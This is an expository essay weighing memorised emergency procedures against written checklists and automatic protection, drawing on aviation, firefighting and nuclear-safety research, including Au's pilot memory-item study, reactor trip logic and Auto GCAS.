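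The stand-up gave students practice in deciding and acting, but it left out much of the noticing and diagnosing. The instructor told the student which engine was on fire and that all the other indications were what one would expect, which a pilot in a real emergency has to work out. A flight instructor who commented on the Air Facts article had seen the result of poor diagnosis in about a dozen recent checks of civilian pilots. Most of them began an emergency procedure promptly, but it often had little to do with the emergency he had described. He still thought bold print was a great tool once the pilot had identified the problem.

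### The F-15 and the move away from memorised steps

The F-15 fighter entered service with no bold-print steps. Its pilots had to think a problem through before acting. Albright had just earned his wings when he heard about this, and he thought the manufacturer was "nuts". Over the years he came to see the sense in it.

Civil aviation has moved in a similar direction, though unevenly. Some manufacturers still put memory items in a box at the top of the checklist, while the flight manuals for several of Gulfstream's newer business jets contain none. Air Facts Journal reports that certification authorities have been trying to reduce the number of memory items in new designs. The Beechcraft King Air 350i, whose certification dates to the 1960s, still has 27. If both generators fail, the pilot must do six things from memory, although the battery will run the essential equipment for at least half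 an hour. A reader replied that more than half of the 27 items amount to putting on an oxygen mask, switching to its microphone and opening the handbook.

Few of the critics want to do away with trained reflexes. The Air Facts article argues that pilots should respond to a stall warning by instinct, and should be as quick to disconnect an autopilot that is doing something they don't understand. It objects that a long list of recited steps mixes these few responses with others that could wait. Albright, who on balance favours memory items, cites a 2013 European Aviation Safety Agency study that recommends preferably fewer than four memory items in a checklist, and never more than six for aircraft with more than one pilot.

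The time available to act is a better basis for choosing which steps to memorise than the severity of the failure. When an engine fails high over the ocean, for example, the aircraft has to descend to an altitude it can hold on its remaining power. Albright advises Gulfstream G450 pilots to memorise the first five steps, because that aircraft cruises close to its best speed for the descent and any delay shortens the distance it can cover. A Bombardier Challenger 605 has almost two minutes before it must start down, so its pilot need only remember to set the working engine to maximum continuous thrust and know where to find the checklist. A Falcon 900, which has three engines, may have more than 15 minutes, so its pilot perhaps needs no memorised steps.

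F-15 pilots ended up with an informal list of memory items anyway. Albright's favourite was for an engine failure during take-off. Its single step was to climb to a safe altitude and then investigate. This required almost no diagnosis and gave pilots time for the thinking the aircraft's designers wanted.

### The rejected take-off

Take-off leaves the crew less time to think than almost any other part of a flight. If an engine fails on the runway, they must either stop before the end or continue and climb away on the remaining power. Either can be safe, but if they brake too late, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway.

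Airline crews work out a decision speed, known as V1, before each take-off, based on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. If an engine fails below V1, the crew stops; above V1, they continue, because the aircraft can still get airborne but may no longer have room to stop. To stop, the pilot must take the first action, such as closing the throttles, by the time the aircraft reaches V1.

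A simplified calculation shows why the crew settles this in advance. Suppose an aircraft accelerates at a rate a to a speed v, travels on at that speed for a time t while the pilot reacts, and then slows down at a rate b. The runway it needs is

v²/2a + vt + v²/2b

In an illustrative rejected takeoff, an aircraft accelerates at 2 metres per second squared to 70 metres per second (about 136 knots), the crew takes two seconds to react, and the aircraft then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It covers 1,225 + 140 + 817 = 2,182 metres, which just fits on a 2,200-metre runway. If the crew took six seconds to react, the aircraft would need 2,462 metres and would go off the end. Reading a page for 20 seconds at that speed would use up 1,400 metres by itself.

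At the gate, the crew uses the performance figures to work out, without time pressure, the speed above which they will continue the takeoff. On the runway, one pilot calls out the speed and the other only has to recognise a failure and take the matching action. Many airlines add a lower threshold, often 80 or 100 knots, above which crews stop only for a short list of serious problems, so a warning about a minor fault beyond that speed needs no discussion.

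Albright's fire light on the T-38 was a case of this kind. The first bold-print step was to push the throttles to maximum, although a pilot reasoning from scratch might well have wanted to shut down the burning engine. Somebody had already considered that and decided that at such a speed the aircraft should take off first.

Deciding beforehand and reacting quickly differ, although drills usually combine them. A driver who swerves to avoid a dog reacts quickly but has decided nothing in advance. A pilot who moved from the US Navy to Northwest Airlines recalled, in another comment on the Air Facts article, that the first item on every emergency checklist there was "DO NOT HURRY". The airline had decided beforehand that its crews should react slowly. Written procedures share the advantage of deciding beforehand, but drills also let the crew use the decision without looking it up.

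When a drill goes badly, more practice at moving the throttles would make the crew faster, but it would not correct a V1 that they had calculated for the wrong weight. A rule about engine failures also does not cover controls that jam just after V1, which may leave the aircraft unable to fly. Captains keep the authority to stop in such a case, and have a second or two to decide.

### How fire commanders decide

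Some fast decisions are not made in advance. A fire officer arriving at a burning building has no equivalent of V1, because no two fires are quite alike. In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein studied how these officers choose what to do. He expected them to narrow their choice to two options under time pressure and compare them.

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1986) describes interviews with 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. The researchers identified 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. At more than 80 percent of these points, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what usually works for that type. The researchers found signs that the commander had compared options at less than 12 percent of them.

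Klein called this *recognition-primed decision*. An expert who recognises a situation knows which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what to do. If there is time, the expert runs through the action mentally to see whether it would work in this building, with this crew. If it would, the expert goes ahead, and if there is a snag, the expert adjusts the plan or moves on to the next one that comes to mind. The expert takes the first workable option, which may not be the best, but a good option at once is often more useful than a slightly better one two minutes later.

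In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein tells of a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The flames did not die down as expected. The living room was hotter than a small kitchen fire could explain, and it was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The fire was in a basement he had not known existed. He had noticed that the fire was not behaving like a kitchen fire, though he had not worked out why.

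The lieutenant's case gives some support to trained response, but not to memorising bold-print steps. He had not been drilled to leave a living room that was too hot and too quiet, but he had seen enough fires to know what to expect. A recruit who had memorised the steps for a kitchen fire might have kept spraying. In Rasmussen's terms, recognising the situation is rule-based, while mentally running through the plan draws on the slower, knowledge-based level.

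The study is limited evidence that fast decisions are good ones. The commanders described past incidents from memory, and people do not always know how they reached a decision. The researchers also chose experienced officers and studied how they decided rather than how often they were right.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won a Nobel prize in economics, had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement. He and Klein worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they reported that they agreed on most points and that their views had seemed to conflict because they had studied different kinds of expert.

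Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The cues in the situation must have a reasonably stable relationship to what happens next or to what action will work, and the person must have had a proper chance to learn that relationship through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess and firefighting largely satisfy both conditions. Picking individual shares satisfies neither very well, yet experienced stock pickers are often just as confident. Kahneman and Klein therefore warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

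Bad feedback can be worse than none. "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) repeats a story about an early twentieth-century physician who was known for spotting which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his predictions by feeling patients' tongues, and did not wash his hands in between. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

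The first condition resembles Shiffrin and Schneider's finding with letters that people learn from a cue only if it keeps its meaning. Many emergencies meet it, because engines and human bodies fail in fairly regular ways. The second is much harder to meet. Anaesthetists so rarely fail to get oxygen into a patient that long service alone can't give them a fire commander's sense of what is typical or make their first impulse reliable.

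Supporters of drills reasonably answer that a simulator can provide the missing cases. A crew can lose an engine at V1 a dozen times in an afternoon and find out within seconds whether each response was right. But the value of this practice depends on the cues. If the instructor always fails the same engine at the same speed, the crew will learn to recognise the exercise, and a real failure with a different noise and a misleading gauge may not resemble anything they have practised. Simulators also don't expose crews to real danger, and according to a Boeing study that Albright cites, pilots without repeated experience of such danger may perform like novices when they face it.

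## The case for automatic protection

Drills can cut a response to a couple of seconds, but some people will always take longer. The crew that put on its oxygen masks from memory had only five seconds to spare. If one crew in a hundred needs 20 seconds to realise what the bang was, that crew may be unable to help itself by then.

Supporters of automatic protection compare the time available to respond with the time within which nearly everyone finishes the response correctly, even on a bad day. If the time available is shorter, they argue, neither written procedures nor drills are an acceptable safeguard, and a machine has to act first. Nuclear regulators have turned this argument into design rules.

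### How a reactor trips

A reactor *trip* is a rapid automatic shutdown. Sensors measure quantities such as the neutron level and coolant pressure, and a protection system compares each reading with a preset limit. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When a reading passes its limit, the system cuts the current and the rods drop in, which stops the chain reaction within a few seconds. Many different faults push the same few readings past their limits, and the first response to all of them is the same, so nobody has to work out which fault has occurred.

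The fuel keeps producing heat after the trip, at first about 6 or 7 percent of full power, and that heat must be removed. Plants therefore also start emergency cooling automatically.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic systems to deal with fast-acting faults without human help. Its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), defines these as faults that typically need a response in less than 30 minutes. Under the guide, operators may start a safety system before it starts itself, but they should not be able to turn off one that is responding correctly. The operators at Three Mile Island did something close to this when they throttled back the emergency cooling water.

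### The 30-minute convention

Engineers "credit" an operator's action when they count on it in the calculations that show a plant to be safe. Under the 30-minute convention, they give no credit for anything an operator does in the first half hour. ONR starts the clock when the control room receives an indication that the plant needs a safety system. Analysts then make a cautious estimate of the time operators need to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. If that takes p minutes and the action itself takes a minutes, the analysis may treat the action as complete no earlier than

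max(30, p) + a

minutes after the indication. This has to come before the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered a real action of this kind when it reviewed what operators should have to do in an emergency. NRC's *Item B-17* describes how the emergency pumps in some reactors drew on a storage tank after a pipe break. Operators had to switch the pumps to recirculating water before the tank ran out, and the time they had depended on the size of the break.

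Suppose the tank lasts 25 minutes, the operators are ready after 12 and the switch takes five. They would probably finish after 17 minutes, eight minutes before the tank runs out. Under the convention, analysts cannot treat the switch as complete until minute 35, so the designer has to automate the switch or install a bigger tank.

ONR describes the half hour as a design principle; it is not a measurement of how long operators take. The principle rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when alarms are going off and they do not yet understand what has happened. The guide also quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which suggests 60 minutes for actions that require someone to go out into the plant.

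In 1982 the NRC put rough numbers on the same idea. It assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, and that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. On these figures, operators fail a tenth as often when they have more time, and automating an early action makes it fail a hundredth as often. The NRC assumed these rates rather than observing them, and it thought a more detailed analysis might change its estimate of the value for money by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

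The American Nuclear Society (ANS) standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sorts operators' actions in a similar way. An earlier edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set time tests that an action had to pass before designers could credit it. If an action failed, designers had to automate it or change the system. A conference paper, *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, describes these tests as simple rules for early design, with deliberately cautious margins. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate and keep track of the time an action needs.

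Regulators make exceptions to the principle. In 2000 NRC staff closed their review without requiring any more automation, concluding that better training, plant-specific simulators and new emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. The new "symptom-based" procedures guide operators by what the instruments show, so a crew can act before it knows which accident it faces. The NRC was therefore willing to rely on written procedures and training for some actions, although it had earlier warned plant owners about a rise in changes that might inappropriately rely on operators instead of automatic equipment (NRC, 1997).

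ONR also allows a person to act sooner when the task is simple enough. Its example is a crane driver who is already controlling the load, faces only a few possible faults, and responds to all of them the same way, by stopping the crane. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants learned to respond automatically to letters under similar conditions.

### Voting among sensors

A protection system with a single sensor can miss a real emergency or cause a *false trip*, a shutdown when nothing is wrong. Adding sensors that can each trip the reactor alone makes a miss less likely but causes more false trips. Requiring every sensor to signal an emergency before a trip has the opposite effect. A common compromise is to install three sensors and trip the reactor when any two signal an emergency, which engineers call two-out-of-three voting.

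If each sensor has a probability p of missing a real emergency, and the sensors fail independently, the system misses it only when at least two of them fail:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p at 1 percent, this comes to 0.0298 percent, about one thirty-fourth of the rate for a single sensor.

A false trip occurs only when two false signals overlap. Suppose each sensor gives one false signal a year and technicians need eight hours to clear it. The three sensors together then give three false signals a year. The chance that one of the other two sensors also gives a false signal in the following eight hours is 2 × 8/8,760, or about 0.18 percent. Multiplying by three gives about 0.0055 false trips a year. The table applies the same assumptions to other arrangements.

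| Signals needed for a trip | Missed trips per million emergencies | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, installed alone | 10,000 | 1 a year |
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 a year |
| Any two of three | 298 | 1 in about 180 years |
| All three | 29,701 | 1 in about 400,000 years |

Of the arrangements compared, only two-out-of-three voting is better than a single sensor on both counts. But the benefit depends on prompt maintenance. If false signals took a month to clear instead of eight hours, the plant would have a false trip about every two years.

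The calculation also assumes that the sensors fail independently, but real sensors may not. For example, a technician might miscalibrate all three. If one in 20 sensor failures had a shared cause that disabled all three, those failures alone would produce 500 missed trips per million emergencies, more than the 298 in the table. Designers can reduce this risk by using different kinds of sensor or by measuring more than one quantity. Voting also can't help a system that reads only one sensor at a time, as the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes did.

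### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

Flying into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine, often because the pilot has become disoriented or lost consciousness. Engineers had tried six warning systems on the aircraft, but Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings were useless to an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that other pilots ignored them or switched them off.

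In September 2014 the US Air Force began fitting the F-16 with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which can fly the aircraft away from the ground by itself. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction* divides such a system into a monitor, which predicts the collision, and a controller, which flies the escape maneuver.

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, the monitor uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on the map and draws a profile of the highest points ahead. It keeps recalculating the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover at that moment. While this path clears the terrain, the pilot flies as usual. When the path is about to meet the terrain, the controller rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

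*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) expresses the aim mathematically. At every time t during the recovery, the aircraft's height must satisfy

h_aircraft(t) ≥ h_terrain(t) + h_buffer

where h_buffer is a fixed safety margin. A recovery counts as "last second" if the path comes close to the margin without crossing it. An earlier recovery would also be safe, but it might interrupt a pilot who was flying low on purpose.

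Test pilots who dived at the ground from many angles did not want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers therefore set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, by which point a pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so. Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* points out that this is much too late for a person to understand the danger and recover, so the system avoids false alarms by using time that would be of no use to a pilot.

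The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes a save recorded by a cockpit camera. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn that reached 8.4 g, and his aircraft dived from 17,000 feet with its nose 55 degrees down. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover. The system began the recovery at about 8,700 feet and 650 knots. An aircraft diving at 55 degrees at that speed loses roughly 900 feet every second. Drilling could not have helped the student recover from the dive, because he was unconscious.

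AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports the highest count, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, which the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business gave when announcing a sale to Israel. Both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and neither includes crashes it failed to prevent. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98 percent of these accidents is also a developer's estimate. Other services seem persuaded. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

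One fixed manoeuvre does not suit every aircraft or situation. A heavily loaded transport may be unable to climb over a mountain and may have to turn away instead. Even in a fighter, pulling up could cause a collision with another aircraft, so the laboratory's separate system for avoiding mid-air collisions has nine manoeuvres to choose from.

The test team also had to decide how much authority to leave with the pilot. At first, pilots could override the system at any time. The team changed this because, as Mark Skoog recalled in notes published by NLR, a Dutch aerospace laboratory, even a slight override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum height. A pilot can still switch the system off or pull harder than it does. The first pilot it saved pulled seven g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. This is similar to ONR's rule that operators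 may add to a safety system's response but not cancel it.

Some civil aircraft now have automatic protection that can take over for much longer. AIN's *Emergency autoland reshapes light aircraft market* (2026) describes the first time Garmin's system for landing without a pilot was used in a real emergency. The system engaged when a twin turboprop lost cabin pressure, and it landed the aircraft near Denver. Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they were in cloud over mountains with ice forming, and chose to let the system finish the flight. The case shows that the system can land an aircraft in poor conditions, though the pilots could have stepped in if it had failed.

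### Bainbridge's objection

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the best-known objection to relying on automation, argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest. An operator who once ran an industrial process by hand now watches a machine run it and takes over when something goes wrong, but may have lost the skill to do so by then.

The first skill lost is manual control, especially timing and judging how far to adjust something. A practised operator makes a few adjustments and the process settles smoothly. Someone out of practice overshoots, has to correct, and cannot easily tell whether strange readings come from the fault or the corrections. The machine usually hands over control when the process is already behaving abnormally, so operators whose skills have declined face a task that requires more skill than usual.

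Understanding of the process fades as well, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

An operator who suddenly has to take over also does not know what the plant has been doing. Operators who worked by hand, she noted, might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Her observation gives some independent support to the 30-minute convention, which allows operators a similar time to catch up.

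People also cannot make up for this by watching closely. Experiments on vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

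She built her case from earlier studies and reasoning, and did not measure how much skill operators lose after automation. The evidence that unused practical skills fade within months supports her. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, revisited her argument three decades later and used case studies from three fields to identify where the problems persist.

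Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost, where a failure takes only seconds and gives no warning. If this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said, the plant should not be built.

### Simple automatic actions and continued practice

One reply is to confine automation to a single, simple action. This works well for Auto GCAS, which takes control only briefly, so the pilot flies nearly the whole sortie and keeps practising the skills that matter. A reactor trip does not take away a useful skill either, since no operator could reliably do the same job in the second or two available. Bainbridge herself recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, as it often is for a crane or a computing job.

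The reply is weaker where stopping does not make things safe. An aircraft in flight has to stay under control until it lands, and a reactor needs cooling long after the control rods have dropped. The automatic system handles the first few seconds, and then operators take over. Bainbridge's objection applies to them almost in full, because they have been supervising the plant more than controlling it.

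Another reply is to keep people in practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift or, where that would be absurd, giving them a simulator. Operators can learn how the process behaves on a basic simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. She thought heavily practised manual responses could "buy time" in slightly slower failures, and that a machine should perform some of the steps if there were too many for one person.

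Regular practice is a good way to keep skills from fading, provided that an organisation pays for it, but the expense is easy to underestimate. As automation improves, operators have fewer chances to take over in real operation, so they need more training to stay capable. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, which is a problem for an organisation that automated to save money on staff.

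Practice is less useful for faults nobody has foreseen, because trainers cannot simulate them. They can still teach general strategies and use faults that the instructor knows but the trainee does not. Written procedures do not solve this problem either. Bainbridge found it ironic that organisations train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the control room to supply intelligence.

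## Whether memory is reliable enough to justify the time it saves

In the cabin-pressure example, the crew working from memory had its masks on 19 seconds before the crew that looked up the procedure. That saving is useful only if people remember the procedure correctly when they did not expect to need it. Airline pilots usually show that they know their memory items at a proficiency check every six or 12 months, and they revise for it. A good result is therefore weak evidence that they would remember the items correctly four months later, without warning.

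### Fifteen pilots tested without warning

*Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* (Au, 2005) describes an attempt to find out how well pilots perform memory items without revising first. Howard Au, who funded the research himself as part of a master's degree, recruited 16 Boeing 737 pilots before or after flights at a major US airline's crew base. He told them he was studying the aircraft's alerting system. He excluded one pilot who guessed the real purpose, leaving six captains and nine first officers. They had flown about 13,400 hours on average, and their last proficiency check had been an average of six months earlier.

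Each pilot sat alone in front of a colour poster of the cockpit, with the airline's handbook within reach. Au described a normal flight, added the signs of a failure, and asked the pilot to react as he would in the air. He used five failures that call for memory items:

- an engine start that the crew must abandon because no oil pressure appears
- an engine that surges, meaning that the airflow through it breaks down with loud bangs
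- a sudden loss of cabin pressure
- runaway stabiliser trim, in which the motor that adjusts the tail keeps running by itself
- the loss of both engines

Many pilots first chose the wrong checklist. The 15 pilots each handled five failures, and Au counted 23 errors in their 75 choices of checklist. When the engine surged, 14 of the 15 first chose another checklist, usually the one for an engine failure or an engine fire, and one of them found the right page only after Au let slip the word "surging". Five pilots first chose the wrong checklist for the engine start. The other three failures caused few errors.

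Au thinks that 20 of the 23 errors came from focusing on a single sign. Pilots who worried most about the bangs turned to the checklist for fire and severe damage, and those who worried about the exhaust temperature turned to the one for overheating. Having the handbook on the table did not prevent these errors of diagnosis.

The written steps did help two pilots recover after opening the wrong page. During the engine start, four pilots had opened the checklist for low oil pressure, which led them to steps for an engine that stops in flight. Two of them noticed that balancing the fuel and preparing for a single-engine landing made no sense in a parked aircraft, and they looked for another page. A third skipped the steps that did not apply until he reached the one that shut the engine down. A pilot working from memory would not have had those absurd instructions as a warning.

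### What the pilots added to the steps

Some pilots who had recognised the failure still changed the procedure. Two of the 15 added steps after the loss of cabin pressure. With the runaway trim, four added an attempt to drive the motor back with the electric trim switches, and one of them also wanted to try the other autopilot. Pilots added the most steps after the loss of both engines, such as pushing the thrust levers forward, starting the auxiliary power unit and turning round to leave the heavy rain that had put the engines out. Au also saw pilots leave steps out or do them in the wrong order, but he reports only the additions in detail, so his study gives no overall rate of misremembered steps.

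Most of the additions were attempts to fix the aircraft. The pilots remembered steps from long experience that were not on the checklist, and not all of them were right. Some additions would only have wasted time, such as closing a valve that is already closed in normal operation. Others could have done harm. Several pilots were willing to let the engines overheat during a restart, against the checklist, which might have ruined engines whose only problem was rain. Two pilots waited three seconds between attempts, a habit from the military. One reversed the trim switches because that had once stopped a real runaway.

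Fifteen pilots are too few for precise rates, and a result of four out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in ten to one in two. Au expects more errors in a real emergency, because being tested in front of a poster isn't frightening. Other features of the test probably made it harder than a real flight. The pilots had no colleague to correct them, and they had to picture the signs from a description, which in one case was misleading. Au also picked failures that have no warning light of their own, where pilots most need to think. The study is good evidence that experienced pilots can get memory items wrong even without stress, but poor evidence of how often they do. Au also did not compare them with a group that read the steps.

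An earlier study at United Airlines, which Au summarises without giving its figures, compared crews who carried out an emergency descent from memory with crews who used the checklist. The checklist crews took longer to complete the steps but reached a safe altitude sooner, so they spent less time in thin air. Crews working from memory occasionally forgot the speedbrake, a set of panels on the wings that lets the aircraft descend faster.

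### The European review of memory items

In September 2011 an ATR 72 turboprop had a serious incident at Copenhagen airport. The Danish Accident Investigation Board afterwards called for a debate on the pros and cons of what it described as a continuing increase in memory items, mainly those for critical phases of flight. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a response by Caroline Maltby, a graduate trainee, titled *Checklist Memory Items* (2013). Maltby found little evidence of any increase. According to the experts she consulted, newer cockpits with electronic displays have fewer memory items than older ones.

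Albright cites this study for a limit of four to six memory items. The study carries less authority than his article suggests, because EASA states that it has not adopted or endorsed the student's opinions. The limit itself has better support, since Maltby took it from guidance by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, which accepts that a pilot flying alone may need to memorise more.

Maltby found few studies of memory items themselves and relied on laboratory studies of stress. In one experiment, healthy adults who took a dose of cortisone that matched acute stress had more trouble recalling a list of words. In later experiments, only people whose bodies responded to stress with cortisol did worse, which suggests that the hormone matters more than the unpleasant experience. Maltby sees no reason why pilots should be different if the emergency is stressful enough.

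That is a reasonable guess for steps a pilot recites. It is less secure for a practised movement, because psychologists distinguish memory for facts and events from memory for how to do something, and a word list tests only the first. The cortisone experiment therefore applies more to recalling 43 words of bold print than to reaching for an oxygen mask.

The review also reports Burian's work with the airline pilot Richard Geven on which memory items go wrong. They said recall depends mainly on the number of steps, their complexity, the cues in the cockpit and the pressure of the situation. The items most prone to error were those for abandoned engine starts and for aircraft that roll, pitch or yaw by themselves. Au's pilots had trouble with the first, and runaway trim is an example of the second.

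### The same emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Geven also published a simulator study, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), with Steve Casner, a NASA research psychologist, and Kent Williams, another airline pilot. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, they first gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in a realistic simulator, just as training presents them, and all 18 responded correctly.

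The researchers then presented the same emergencies in circumstances that differed from the usual exercise. The pilots often struggled or made critical errors, although they had just shown that they remembered what to do and could do it. In Geven's view, they lacked practice at recognising an emergency in the various forms it can take.

This result makes it hard to describe the reliability of memory with a single number. Eighteen flawless performances are strong evidence of good recall when the cue is familiar, although with so few pilots the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15 percent. A regulator who watched only the standard exercise would have approved all of the pilots without seeing that they were much less reliable when the cue changed.

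### Startle and surprise

*Startle* is the body's reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. The person flinches, their heart speeds up, and they briefly stop what they were doing. *Surprise* is the reaction to events that don't fit what a person expected. An explosion can cause both, while an airspeed reading that gradually becomes inaccurate may surprise a pilot without startling them.

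Startle and surprise affect a trained response differently. Startle mostly delays it. A pilot who flinches for two seconds still has the right action ready afterwards, although two seconds can be much of the little time available. Surprise can leave the pilot with no action ready, because none of the familiar patterns seems to match. The pilot has to find an explanation, check it against the instruments, and perhaps reject it and look for another. This is slow, and startle or tiredness makes it harder.

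If surprise is the main difficulty, repeating the standard exercise more often may help little, and varied practice should help more. Dutch researchers tested this with 20 airline pilots in a simulator that flew like a light twin-propeller aircraft, which most of them did not know well. All the pilots practised 14 short runs with an engine failure or a jammed rudder, flying for about half an hour in total. Ten of them knew before each run what would fail, and practised each failure several times in a row. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the failures and varied the side, the timing and the wind. Before the first run of each pair, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong.

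During training, the pilots given varied practice took longer to work out what had failed. The test that followed took place at an unfamiliar airport with a crosswind. The right engine slowly lost most of its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land, a pilot had to realise that uneven thrust would overpower the remaining controls if the aircraft flew too slowly, and either keep the speed up or use little power.

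Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had repeated the standard runs. Of the other eight, four came down elsewhere and four lost control. Three pilots in this group responded to the loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse.

The pilots with varied practice were no quicker to name the failures in the test, so their advantage seems to lie in what they did next. They had not become better at handling surprises in general, since the two groups did about equally well in a separate test with an airspeed indicator that drifted from the true speed. Varied practice had taught them how uneven thrust behaves, and they could apply that in a new situation. The pilots were tested almost immediately after practice, so the experiment does not show whether the advantage would last until their next simulator session. The size of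 the difference is also uncertain because each group had only ten pilots.

These results are compatible with those of Shiffrin and Schneider, whose participants learned an automatic response only when the targets stayed the same. The Dutch researchers kept the required response to a failed engine the same and varied the wind, the timing and the side, which a pilot has to look past to recognise the failure. An instructor can keep the link between the emergency and the response constant while varying everything around it.

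### How much people lose between drills

A well-learned response may be gone nine months later. Arthur and colleagues pooled results from about 50 reports on skills that people had learned and then stopped using. The loss since the end of training ranged from almost nothing on the same day to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. At that point the average person would do worse than about 92 percent of people fresh from training.

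The figure for the longest gap comes from only three data points and is nearer 1.3 in the detailed results. In between, losses rise from about 1.0 in the first week to 1.5 in the second, but are only 0.65 between one and three months. Researchers tested different tasks after different gaps, so the effect of time is mixed up with the effect of the task. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* pooled 111 results from training for work and found a much smaller average loss of 0.38, with no clear linear relation to the length of the gap. Neither analysis alone is enough to set a schedule for drills.

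The largest review is more useful because it estimates the monthly loss. *Procedural skill retention and decay* puts it at 0.08 standard deviations for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. At that rate, a pilot checked every six months would lose about half a standard deviation of accuracy between checks, and a pilot checked yearly would lose nearly a whole one. People took 13 months to lose half of their gain in speed, about twice as long as for accuracy.

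The difference between the loss of accuracy and the loss of speed matters a great deal for memory items. Arthur and colleagues found a still larger gap, with a loss of 1.00 on tests of accuracy and 0.32 on tests of speed. Someone who has not practised for a while may therefore act almost as fast as before but make more mistakes, and the speed of the response will not reveal the problem to them or to anyone watching. The gap should be interpreted with some caution because people can always go faster by taking less care, and the 2025 review warns that researchers have to allow for this trade-off.

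In his dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) draws on nearly the same studies and estimates that people lose the whole gain from training within one to two and a half years. He counted only tests in which people carried out a physical task, because a person can describe a procedure perfectly and still be unable to do it. His estimates therefore apply to putting on the mask and moving the levers, not to reciting the steps in front of a squadron. In one study he cites, only 5 percent of medical students who had qualified in first aid and basic life support could pass the test again two years later.

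Airline pilots probably lose less than this, because they have relearned the same drills many times. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), to which Casner contributed, found that instrument scanning and aircraft control held up reasonably well in pilots who rely on automation. Their thinking skills held up less well, and seemed to depend on how closely they followed what the automation was doing. This fits Au's results, in which diagnosis caused much of the trouble.

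### A break-even rule

The choice between memory and the page is a trade of seconds against errors. Let c be the cost of each second of delay, s the number of seconds that memory saves, Δp the extra probability of an error when people work from memory, and L the cost of that error. Memory is the better choice when

c × s > Δp × L

The following numbers are for illustration. Suppose that memory saves 20 seconds, about the time it takes to find and read a page. Suppose it also raises the chance of an error by 17 percentage points, which is the gap between the surgical teams that worked from memory and those that used checklists. Call the cost of an error 100 units. The right-hand side is then 0.17 × 100 = 17 units, and memory breaks even when

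c = 17 / 20 = 0.85 units per second

If each second of delay costs more than 0.85 units, people should act from memory. If it costs less, they should read.

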